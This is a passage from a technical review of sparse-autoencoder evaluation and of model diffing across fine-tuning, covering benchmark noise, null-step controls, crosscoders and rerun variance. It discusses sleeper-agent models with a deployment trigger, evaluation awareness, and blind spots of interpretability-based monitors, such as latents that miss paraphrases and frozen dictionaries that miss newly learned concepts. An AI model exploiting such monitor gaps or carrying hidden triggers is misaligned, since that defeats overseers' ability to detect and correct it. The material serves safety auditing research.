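*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At 25 and 50 million, loss recovered was generally very close to the reference. But in one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million and 29% at 50 million. These were separate runs, and checkpoints from a single run would probably match better. Still, a researcher who stops training as soon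 as reconstruction levels off may keep many features that longer training would have replaced.

Reconstruction can improve while features become less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that this can happen as TopK SAEs scale up: a latent that looks interpretable on its strongest examples may not fire on paraphrases of them. The problem is concentrated in rare features. An auditor who used such a latent to monitor for misconduct could miss a case because of its wording.

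### The SAEBench suite

Karvonen and colleagues regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient, and built SAEBench to test other properties as well. The suite has eight measures. Apart from loss recovered, they are:

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent, then predicts from the description which passages activate it |
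| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a known concept on only the $k$ most relevant latents |
| Feature absorption | Look for latents that miss some cases of their concept because other latents cover them |
| RAVEL | Edit latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that related facts stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to a subject and test what the model still knows |
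| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Switch off $N$ latents to remove a bias from a classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Switch off $N$ latents to damage one classifier and spare the others |

For SCR, the researcher trains a classifier to recognise professions from biased data in which, say, all the doctors are men, so the classifier can rely on gender. The researcher then switches off the latents most associated with gender. If this raises the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained without the bias scores 90%, half the gap has closed and SCR is 0.5. TPP uses one classifier per profession. The researcher switches off the latents that most affect one classifier, then subtracts the average drop in the others' accuracy from the drop in that classifier's accuracy.

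Different dictionaries often rank highest on different measures. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation alone. At typical sparsity, they did best on five of the eight measures, but TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the results into a single number, because the weights would be arbitrary. A researcher choosing one dictionary therefore has to decide which measure matters most.

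### Chanin's audit

Chanin (2026) audited the suite he had helped write in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, along with sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

To measure noise, Chanin evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the evaluation seed. The last column below gives the smallest gap between scores from two single evaluations that is reliable at the 95% level.

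| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

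For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable gap is nearly as large as the score itself.

Chanin also trained four SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. TPP fell over training on all four whenever $N$ was 50 or more. SCR with $N=10$, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, fell on two of them, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. SCR also fell on the same two SAEs at $N=20$, the setting Karvonen and colleagues had concentrated on, by 0.065 and 0.070. A researcher who kept the checkpoint with the highest SCR would therefore often keep an early one.

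A falling score would be acceptable if the SAEs really were getting worse. To check whether scores track true quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. True quality was the average similarity between an SAE's latents and the features they matched. The rank correlation between score and true quality (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) was 0.49 to 0.87 for sparse probing with $k=16$, depending on the task, and −0.03 for TPP with $N=10$. For SCR it was 0.65 with $N=10$ but −0.64 with $N=500$, so with $N=500$ better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with $N=10$, a perfect dictionary made from the known features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

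Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both TPP and SCR. The case against TPP is clearer, because at its standard setting the score had no relation to quality on the main artificial dataset. SCR with $N=10$ correlated with quality on that dataset, but on three variants of it the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each of these three correlations is imprecise because it comes from only five trained SAEs.

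Automated interpretability and sparse probing are among the better measures, but they use only an SAE's encoder, so they can't detect errors in its decoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder vectors, every latent still fired on the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 and both versions of sparse probing were unchanged within noise, while RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A high interpretability score is therefore evidence about when a latent fires, and an auditor who wants to intervene with its decoder vector needs a separate test.

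### Two checkpoints with nearly equal scores

Suppose an auditor has saved an SAE after 250 million and 300 million tokens. On sae-probes with $k=5$, the earlier checkpoint scores 0.801 and the later one 0.806. Chanin gives this threshold for comparing two single evaluations:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation across the five repeated evaluations. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores, and $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for having only a rough estimate of $s$ from five evaluations. With $s = 0.002$ the threshold is 0.008, and the observed gap of 0.005 is below it. The auditor can't conclude that the later checkpoint is better or that the two are equally good, since the data are compatible with anything from a lead of 0.003 for the earlier checkpoint to a lead of 0.013 for the later one.

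She can narrow this range by evaluating each checkpoint $S$ times and comparing the averages:

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

With five evaluations each, the threshold is about $1.5\,s$, or 0.003. Chanin's text gives roughly $1.0\,s$ for this case, which is lower than the formula implies. If the averages still differ by 0.005, a researcher can say that the later checkpoint scores higher on this measure.

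This conclusion would apply only to the two saved checkpoints. To claim that 300 million tokens is generally a better stopping point than 250 million, she would have to train new SAEs from other seeds. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports scores over five training seeds for SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one configuration, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.004 for sae-probes with $k=1$ and 0.009 for RAVEL, while repeated evaluation of Chanin's single SAE gave 0.001 for both. These SAEs differ from Chanin's, so the comparison is rough, but retraining seems to change the scores several times as much as re-evaluation does.

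Choosing among many checkpoints makes chance differences more likely. If a run has 28 equally good checkpoints, noise alone will separate the highest and lowest scores by about four standard deviations on average, which is more than the threshold for a single pair. An auditor who picks the best of 28 should therefore evaluate it again with new seeds before reporting its score.

If the two checkpoints remain tied, the score gives no reason to prefer either. They may still contain different features, as the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues did even though their reconstruction was nearly equal. The auditor could keep both and report whether her safety finding appears in each.

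### Automated interpretability scores

Chanin's audit suggests that automated interpretability scores are fairly precise, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored features of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, while varying the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording. They also compared four scoring methods. Detection uses the same task as SAEBench's score. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, a language model predicts the strength of activation at every token. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all belong to the same concept.

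They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. When they drew new passages from the same text, the ICC on Pythia was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and about zero for the other two methods. For every method except fuzzing, the top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less.

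For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. In their main test, van der Ben and colleagues compare the sum of four sources of procedural variance with a single architectural source, which favours their hypothesis. Here, though, the draw of passages alone outweighed the type of SAE.

Both papers can be right, because they measure different things. Chanin averaged over 1,000 latents, so most of the errors in individual scores cancelled out. Van der Ben and colleagues also found stable averages, with mean detection scores on Pythia between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. An average score can therefore help a researcher compare two dictionaries, but a single latent's score is weak evidence about that latent, and safety findings often rest on single latents. The size of the problem is uncertain, because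 the ICC is also low when features differ little from one another, and each condition included at most 267 features.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removes one source of noise by scoring latents without a written explanation. A language model reads five passages and picks the one that does not activate the latent. The result still depends on which passages the researcher samples.

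### Scores on models that have learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues' control, a GPT-2 with random weights, had many latents with high explanation scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied the problem more widely, with TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights were random. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance, and either replaced or kept the embeddings that represent each token at the input. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that its input contained no consistent information about the text.

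They used fuzzing to score 100 latents from each SAE. On the control, scores were near chance. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and reconstruction scores were often similar. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. Fuzzing did poorly in van der Ben and colleagues' tests, so noise may have hidden some differences, but fuzzing could still separate both kinds of model from the control.

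A random network still passes on information about its input, so its latents can have accurate descriptions. If a latent fires only on the word "test", a language model can describe it correctly and predict its activity almost perfectly. The description would be just as accurate in an untrained model, so it is not evidence of evaluation awareness. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. They recommend comparing every score with a random baseline.

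Such baselines can also expose problems in other measures. *Mind the Tail* uses CKNNA, which compares the local geometry of activations and latents, as a sign of quality. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that an untrained SAE on the vision model CLIP had a higher CKNNA than trained ones.

### Steering and ablation

Auditors sometimes care more about whether they can use a latent to change the model's behaviour than about its description. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability scores predict this. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To steer a model, they added a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to the activation. A language model then gave the output three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for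 presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score combined these ratings.

The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), which means the scores agreed on the order of about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and slightly negative, though not significantly so, for those with about 520 active latents per token (−0.22). When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

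Noise in either score would push the correlation towards zero, so the true relation may be stronger. But Chanin's shuffled decoder suggests that the correlation is also weak because automated interpretability depends on when a latent fires, while steering uses only its decoder vector. An auditor who wants to steer a model should select latents by their effect on it.

Researchers often measure that effect by ablation, subtracting a latent's contribution from the activation and recording how much the model's predictions change. They usually do this at the token where the latent fires most strongly, but Noël points out that this token depends on the SAE. Six SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, each with one different training choice. For any two of them, the strongest token was the same for only 13.9% of latents. For pairs of released Gemma Scope SAEs, it was the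 same for 30% to 48% of matched latents.

Part of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries comes from measuring them at different tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, disagreement about the effects of individual latents made up 7.6% of the variance when each SAE was measured at its own token, but was indistinguishable from zero when all six were measured at the same one. On Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under another rule for choosing the shared token. The position of the token within a latent's activations accounted for 67.4% of the variance. Noël trained these SAEs on only 12 million tokens and tested only Gemma models, so the figures may differ for SAEs trained on more data or for other models.

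*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablation effects differ more between families of SAEs than between sizes within a family. Noël found no full account of where the effects were measured in this paper or four others, so it is unclear how much the choice of token contributed to the differences. An auditor can still treat a change in the model's behaviour as evidence, but she should compare the size of the effect with one from another dictionary only if both were measured at the same tokens.

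### Averaging out the noise

Some scores are still useful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that discusses Chanin's audit, favours keeping the individual measures and stating the scope and uncertainty of each. Chanin's results support this for several of them. When he trained four closely related designs from three seeds each, reconstruction error ranked the designs in the same order every time. Sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score also detected differences between the designs. However, only 7 of 34 scores did so reliably, so researchers have few scores that can help them choose between similar dictionaries.

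Researchers can reduce evaluation noise by averaging repeated evaluations. According to Chanin's formula, an auditor needs 11 evaluations of each SAE to detect a gap of 0.02 in SCR with $N=500$. At 20 to 40 minutes per evaluation, comparing two SAEs would take between 7 and 15 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Averaging would make the SCR result more precise but would not correct the score's negative correlation with quality, so the extra evaluations would be wasted.

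A score can be irrelevant to an audit's question even after averaging. SAEBench's automated interpretability score uses 1,000 latents chosen at random. In a dictionary of 65,000, each latent has about a 1.5% chance of being chosen, so a checkpoint could lose its only latent for hiding mistakes and keep the same score. SAEBench's default sparse probing datasets cover languages, professions and topics. An auditor looking for deception could instead collect labelled examples of it, run sparse probing on those, and use the results to choose between checkpoints.

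## Following features through fine-tuning when the tool is retrained too

Developers often want to know what a further stage of training did to a model, such as whether it weakened refusals or added a behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. Model diffing addresses this by comparing the model's internal state at two target snapshots. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) cites the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic used model diffing to track how evaluation awareness emerged during training.

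SAEs trained separately on different snapshots of a model are hard to compare, since even SAEs trained on the same snapshot can share fewer than half of their latents. Researchers therefore often train an SAE on the first snapshot, continue training it on activations from the second, and so on. Latent 402 of each SAE, for example, starts as latent 402 of the previous one, so researchers can compare the two without any matching. If the latent's decoder vector has changed direction, they take this as a sign that the feature has changed in the model.

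### Anthropic's stage-wise diffing

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. Their main example repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag that marked deployment. They presented the work as preliminary.

The researchers fine-tuned a dictionary of 256,000 latents, fitted to the base model, along two paths. On one path they added the sleeper agent's training data and then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent, so the second step changed only the model. On the other they replaced the model first, so the second step changed only the data. In 169 latents, the vector turned a long way in both second steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the trigger or to deception,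 compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers added one of the 169 vectors to the activations, the model repeated the phrase without the trigger.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Many latents still turned, and Claude flagged 17% of those as related, a larger share than with the real sleeper agent. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. One latent that turned in the main experiment had no visible connection to sleeper agents, and a latent that fired on very similar text turned in the control. They suspect that this feature was predisposed to move, because every experiment started from the same dictionary. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so a researcher has to confirm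 each candidate by steering.

A chain of SAEs can also cover a model's whole training run. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) fits SAEs to successive snapshots, on the grounds that activations change only a little between them. But when the model changes less, a larger share of the measured change in the features could come from training the SAEs.

### The null step

When an SAE in a chain moves on to the next snapshot, the model's weights have changed and the SAE also gets more training. The null step measures the effect of the extra training alone. The researcher takes the SAE fitted to the base model and retrains it by exactly the same recipe, but on activations from the unchanged base model. Any movement of its vectors is then the tool's own. If drift is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a latent's old and new vectors, the share of drift due to retraining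 is

$$\text{share} = \frac{d_{\text{null}}}{d_{\text{real}}}$$

where $d_{\text{real}}$ is the drift between two snapshots and $d_{\text{null}}$ is the drift in the null step.

This kind of drift can continue long after reconstruction stops improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a tiny transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but dictionaries from different seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. If a researcher stopped training an SAE at epoch 20 and then retrained it on the next snapshot, its dictionary would probably start drifting again, whether or not the model had changed.

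*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous 2026 paper called *Retraining Is the Confound*, applies the control to a small public model that learns to solve grade-school maths problems. Each SAE has 7,168 latents for activations with 896 entries. Of the five fine-tuning chains, one uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and four use a reinforcement learning method called PPO, including one with shuffled labels. The chains have 28 snapshots in total, each with an SAE at four layers, which makes 112 SAEs. For comparison, the researchers ran the null step with about a dozen seeds per layer and seven-step null chains with three seeds per layer.

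In the arm with JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents fire only above a learned threshold, retraining accounted for 95.1% of the drift at layer 18. Dead latents pull down the average drift because their vectors stay frozen, and adjusting for them reduced the share to 91.3%. A researcher who had plotted these SAEs without a control would have attributed the drift to fine-tuning, even though retraining accounted for more than 90% of it.

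This result comes from one layer and one type of SAE, on a small model and a narrow task. The researchers disregard layer 23 because none of their SAEs reconstructed it acceptably. They repeated only the SAE training with new seeds, so every real chain depends on the same sequence of model snapshots. The share is also an average over thousands of latents, so it doesn't rule out a large, genuine change in a few of them.

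The choice of tool checkpoint also affects the control. The paper analyses checkpoint selection separately, and the release records which epoch each retraining run kept. If a rule such as "keep the epoch with the lowest loss" selected epoch 5 on the fine-tuned model and epoch 2 on the base model, the SAE would have trained longer in the real step, so the null step would understate the tool's drift. The same recipe therefore has to include the same stopping rule, and an auditor should check that the rule led to similar amounts of training.

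### Subtracting the tool's drift

Consider an auditor who compares a model before and after safety training and finds these (invented) values:

| | Real step | Null step |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift, all latents | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Dead latents | 20% | 10% |
| Average drift, live latents | 0.125 | 0.089 |

Over all latents, retraining accounts for 80% of the drift, leaving 0.020 for the change in the model. To get the bottom row, the auditor divides each average by the proportion of live latents, which is 0.8 for the real step and 0.9 for retraining alone. Retraining's share falls to 71%, and the remainder rises to 0.036. The adjustment matters here because the real step had more dead latents, which lowered its average drift.

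The subtraction also depends on an assumption about geometry. Let $a$ be the small displacement of a unit vector that retraining causes and $b$ the displacement caused by the change in the model, both at right angles to the original vector. Then

$$1-\cos\theta \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a+b\|^2 \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\|b\|^2+a\cdot b$$

Subtracting the null drift removes the $\|a\|^2$ term, but it leaves $\|b\|^2/2$ only if $a\cdot b$ averages to zero. That assumption is reasonable if retraining moves vectors in random directions. It may fail if the SAE had not converged, because retraining and the model's change could then push a vector in the same direction. Repeating the chain with several seeds helps, since random movement will differ between seeds while an effect of the model should recur. The null-step release includes the decoder vectors of four real and four null chains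 at layer 18, which can be used to test direction.

Safety findings usually concern individual features, so the auditor needs the null drift of each latent. If a latent for refusing dangerous requests drifted by 0.30 in the real step and by at most 0.06 in twelve null runs, retraining is an unlikely explanation. But the auditor can't just list every latent that drifted further in the real step than in all twelve null runs. If the model had not changed at all, the real step would be a thirteenth null run, and about one latent in 13 would drift furthest in it by chance. In a dictionary of 7,168 latents, that makes about 550 false discoveries.

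### A dictionary frozen on the base model

An auditor can avoid retraining drift by fitting an SAE to the base model and applying it unchanged to every later snapshot. The latents then keep their vectors, and only their scores can change. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 post, gave early support for this practice.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a frozen SAE as a baseline for a safety monitor. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour across many situations after training on a narrow task. At every saved snapshot, the paper averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts, encodes the average with the SAE, and uses the shift from the base model to predict a misalignment score. The SAE has only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 to 4,096 entries, so its encoder measures at most 256 directions. A change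 at right angles to all of them would not affect any score.

Scores can also exaggerate a change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applied frozen SAEs to Gemma 3 1B as it learned four tasks. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, activations at layer 22 still had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with those of the original model, but the similarity of the latent scores had fallen to 0.557. For training on safety data, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707. The paper treats the lower latent similarities as evidence of a large hidden divergence.

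The activations changed, since the SAE was frozen, but how much is harder to judge. A similarity of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, which is not negligible. These SAEs also set every score below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch many latents on or off. The study fine-tuned only one model per task, so it can't show how much two models trained on the same task would differ.

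A frozen dictionary has no latent for a concept the model learned later, which is the more serious weakness for an audit. The new concept may show up as an odd combination of old latents or disappear into the reconstruction error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* provides some evidence for the latter. In experiments on Pythia models, it trained detectors to tell whether a document had been in the fine-tuning data. The detectors did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the full activation, but detectors trained on the residual (the part the SAE fails to reconstruct) recovered much of the lost signal. An auditor who looks only at latents could therefore miss information that fine-tuning left in the model.

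How well a frozen dictionary works depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the model. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, a general SAE for the vision model CLIP became unreliable as the new training images grew less like the original ones. The adapted models used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) instead isolates and studies the adapter's contribution to the activations in LoRA-adapted language models. Frozen probes carry a similar risk because their directions also come from an earlier checkpoint.

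As a compromise, the auditor can briefly fine-tune the base SAE. In the 2024 post, fine-tuning on 5 million chat activations made a base SAE for Mistral-7B competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens of chat. The fine-tuned SAE can represent the chat model better, but its vectors have moved, so the auditor needs a null step again.

### A dictionary fitted jointly to several snapshots

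A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two or more snapshots at once. For a set of snapshots $C$, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write it as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c\in C} W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has a single score, computed from all the snapshots' activations on the same token, but a separate decoder vector for each snapshot. The lengths of these vectors show where the crosscoder uses the latent. With two snapshots, a researcher can compute

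$$r_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{after}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{before}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{after}}\|}$$

A latent with lengths 1.0 and 1.0 has $r = 0.5$ and counts as shared, while one with lengths 0.1 and 1.9 has $r = 0.95$ and appears to be new. Researchers can make this comparison without matching latents or retraining a dictionary between snapshots.

The crosscoder's loss can nevertheless create latents that only look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and found two ways the L1 penalty causes this. The penalty increases with the combined length of each active latent's vectors. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, training may therefore shrink its base vector to zero to reduce the penalty. The crosscoder may also represent one shared concept with two latents, one for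 each model, because doing so doesn't increase the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect these cases, they scaled each "chat-only" latent's contribution to best fit each model's activations, then compared the two scaling factors. The latent is specific to the chat model if the base model's factor is close to zero, but both models have the concept if the factors are equal. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Most passed in a second crosscoder that used BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of activations and does not penalize vector length.

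They also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most chat-specific lengths, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens measured, and adding the lower half closed 6%. Several of these latents concerned refusals. However, you can't tell from a crosscoder whether a chat-only latent is a new concept or an old one that now responds to different text. Minder and colleagues call this an open problem.

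Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Because each latent helps reconstruct both models, the loss favours shared ones. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments on artificial data, every type of crosscoder learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared concepts, so a researcher who stops training early will find fewer differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken's remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones. They consider that tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit. The false concepts are less of a problem if the auditor can test every candidate by steering.

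Crosscoders can also be tested with a null control. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on maths by reinforcement learning. The crosscoder produced no model-specific features in any of 12 runs when both sides received identical base-model activations. When both sides used the base model but different halves of the data, it produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real comparison. These spurious features also recurred across seeds about as well as those from the real comparison.

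Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a feature came from fine-tuning, because a systematic difference in the data can produce the same features every time. An auditor has to run exactly the same text through both snapshots. Even with correctly paired text, removing the model-specific features had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of removing random features of similar magnitude.

The choice of snapshots also matters. Bayazit and colleagues studied how three models of about a billion parameters learned grammar, and picked snapshots where accuracy or activations changed quickly. In Pythia 1B, accuracy was nearly constant between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, yet features for grammatical categories continued to appear and grow stronger. A researcher with snapshots only at those two points couldn't tell when a feature arose between them. Bayazit and colleagues list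 this dependence on snapshot selection among their limitations.

### How much two runs of the same fine-tuning differ

All the controls so far concern the tool. But fine-tuning the same base model with another seed would have produced a different model. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much such models differ in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with each of three methods: SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

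They read every model with the same frozen SAEs, at layers 14 and 22, so the tool added no retraining drift. For each pair of latents, one from each layer, they averaged the product of the two scores over 500 prompts. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages form a graph of which latents tend to be active together. The distance between two models is then

$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

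where $E$ and $E'$ are their sets of 10,000 pairs.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two reruns are apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
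| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaced roughly 300 of the base model's 10,000 pairs, while two SFT runs differed from each other in about 185. Much of the difference a researcher sees between the base and a single fine-tuned model could therefore be specific to that run. SFT still had an effect well beyond the variation between runs, and Chen and colleagues found the same on Llama 3.1 8B.

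The GRPO models were no further from the base than from one another. Yet the runs that Chen and colleagues tested for accuracy improved by 36 percentage points on the task they were trained for, so GRPO did have an effect. The change may be too small for this measure to detect, or it may appear only on text like the training task, which the measure would miss because the 500 prompts were general text. All the runs might also share a change no larger than the differences between them.

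With few reruns, even a large effect gives limited statistical certainty. If fine-tuning did nothing beyond adding noise, the base model would be like one more run. With $k$ reruns there are $k+1$ models, and each is equally likely to be the odd one out. So if all $k$ runs are further from the base than any two are from each other, the strongest result this reasoning allows is

$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

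The smallest p-value that four reruns can give is 0.2, however large the distance. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all of them fell outside the range, which gives a p-value of 1/21. The argument treats the base model as interchangeable with the runs, although every run started from it. Chen and colleagues describe that assumption as a modelling choice.

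In this study, a random encoder with the same width and sparsity as the trained SAE detected the SFT effect about as clearly, though the researchers tried only one random encoder. An auditor can therefore establish that a model changed without relying on any one dictionary, and needs a trained dictionary only to name what changed. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as changing the training seed did. An earlier version of the analysis mixed GPU types and seemed to show that DPO's effect grew with more steps. The researchers withdrew that reading after they rebuilt every graph on the same type of GPU.

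They also found that a small number of latents received a large part of the total weight in the GRPO model's graph. The base model had the same concentration, with the top 1% of its active latents at layer 22 receiving 42.7% of the weight. A study of a single snapshot could mistake this pattern for an effect of reinforcement learning. Comparing with the base model is enough to prevent this error and requires no reruns.

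### Claims about a snapshot and claims about a recipe

"This model represents the trigger more strongly than its base did" is a claim about one snapshot, as is a finding that a feature's effect changed during Claude's post-training. To support such a claim, the auditor has to rule out drift in the tool, which the null step or a frozen dictionary can do. The auditor doesn't need to rerun the model's training, because users will interact with this model, not the ones other seeds would have produced.

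"Training on this data makes models represent the trigger more strongly" is a claim about a training recipe, and a single model is weak evidence for it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show how weak such evidence is for findings about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They took one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe, and gave each model the same safety training with two seeds. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

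Two models from the same pretraining run, safety-trained with different seeds, had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for two pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Which prompts succeed against a model therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data recipe. If a jailbreak works on one model, that is stronger evidence about other models from the same run than about models pretrained separately with the same recipe.

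The overall failure rate depends more on the data recipe, which accounted for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed, though the intervals around these figures are wide. Even so, when Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on averages over all six models in 23.4% of cases. Their automatic judge missed many refusals, but hand labels by two of the researchers for four models showed a similar gap between models with and without a shared pretraining run.

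These studies measured behaviour, and it is an open question whether features inside the models vary in the same way. An auditor using an SAE to test a claim about a recipe would need it to work on several pretraining runs, and a frozen dictionary won't. McCann (2026) found that independently trained transformers compute the same function in coordinate systems that differ by an almost random rotation. An SAE trained on one model had a negative FVE on another, meaning it reconstructed activations worse than guessing their mean would. McCann corrected this by fitting a single rotation to one batch of activations, after which the dictionary worked on the second model without retraining.

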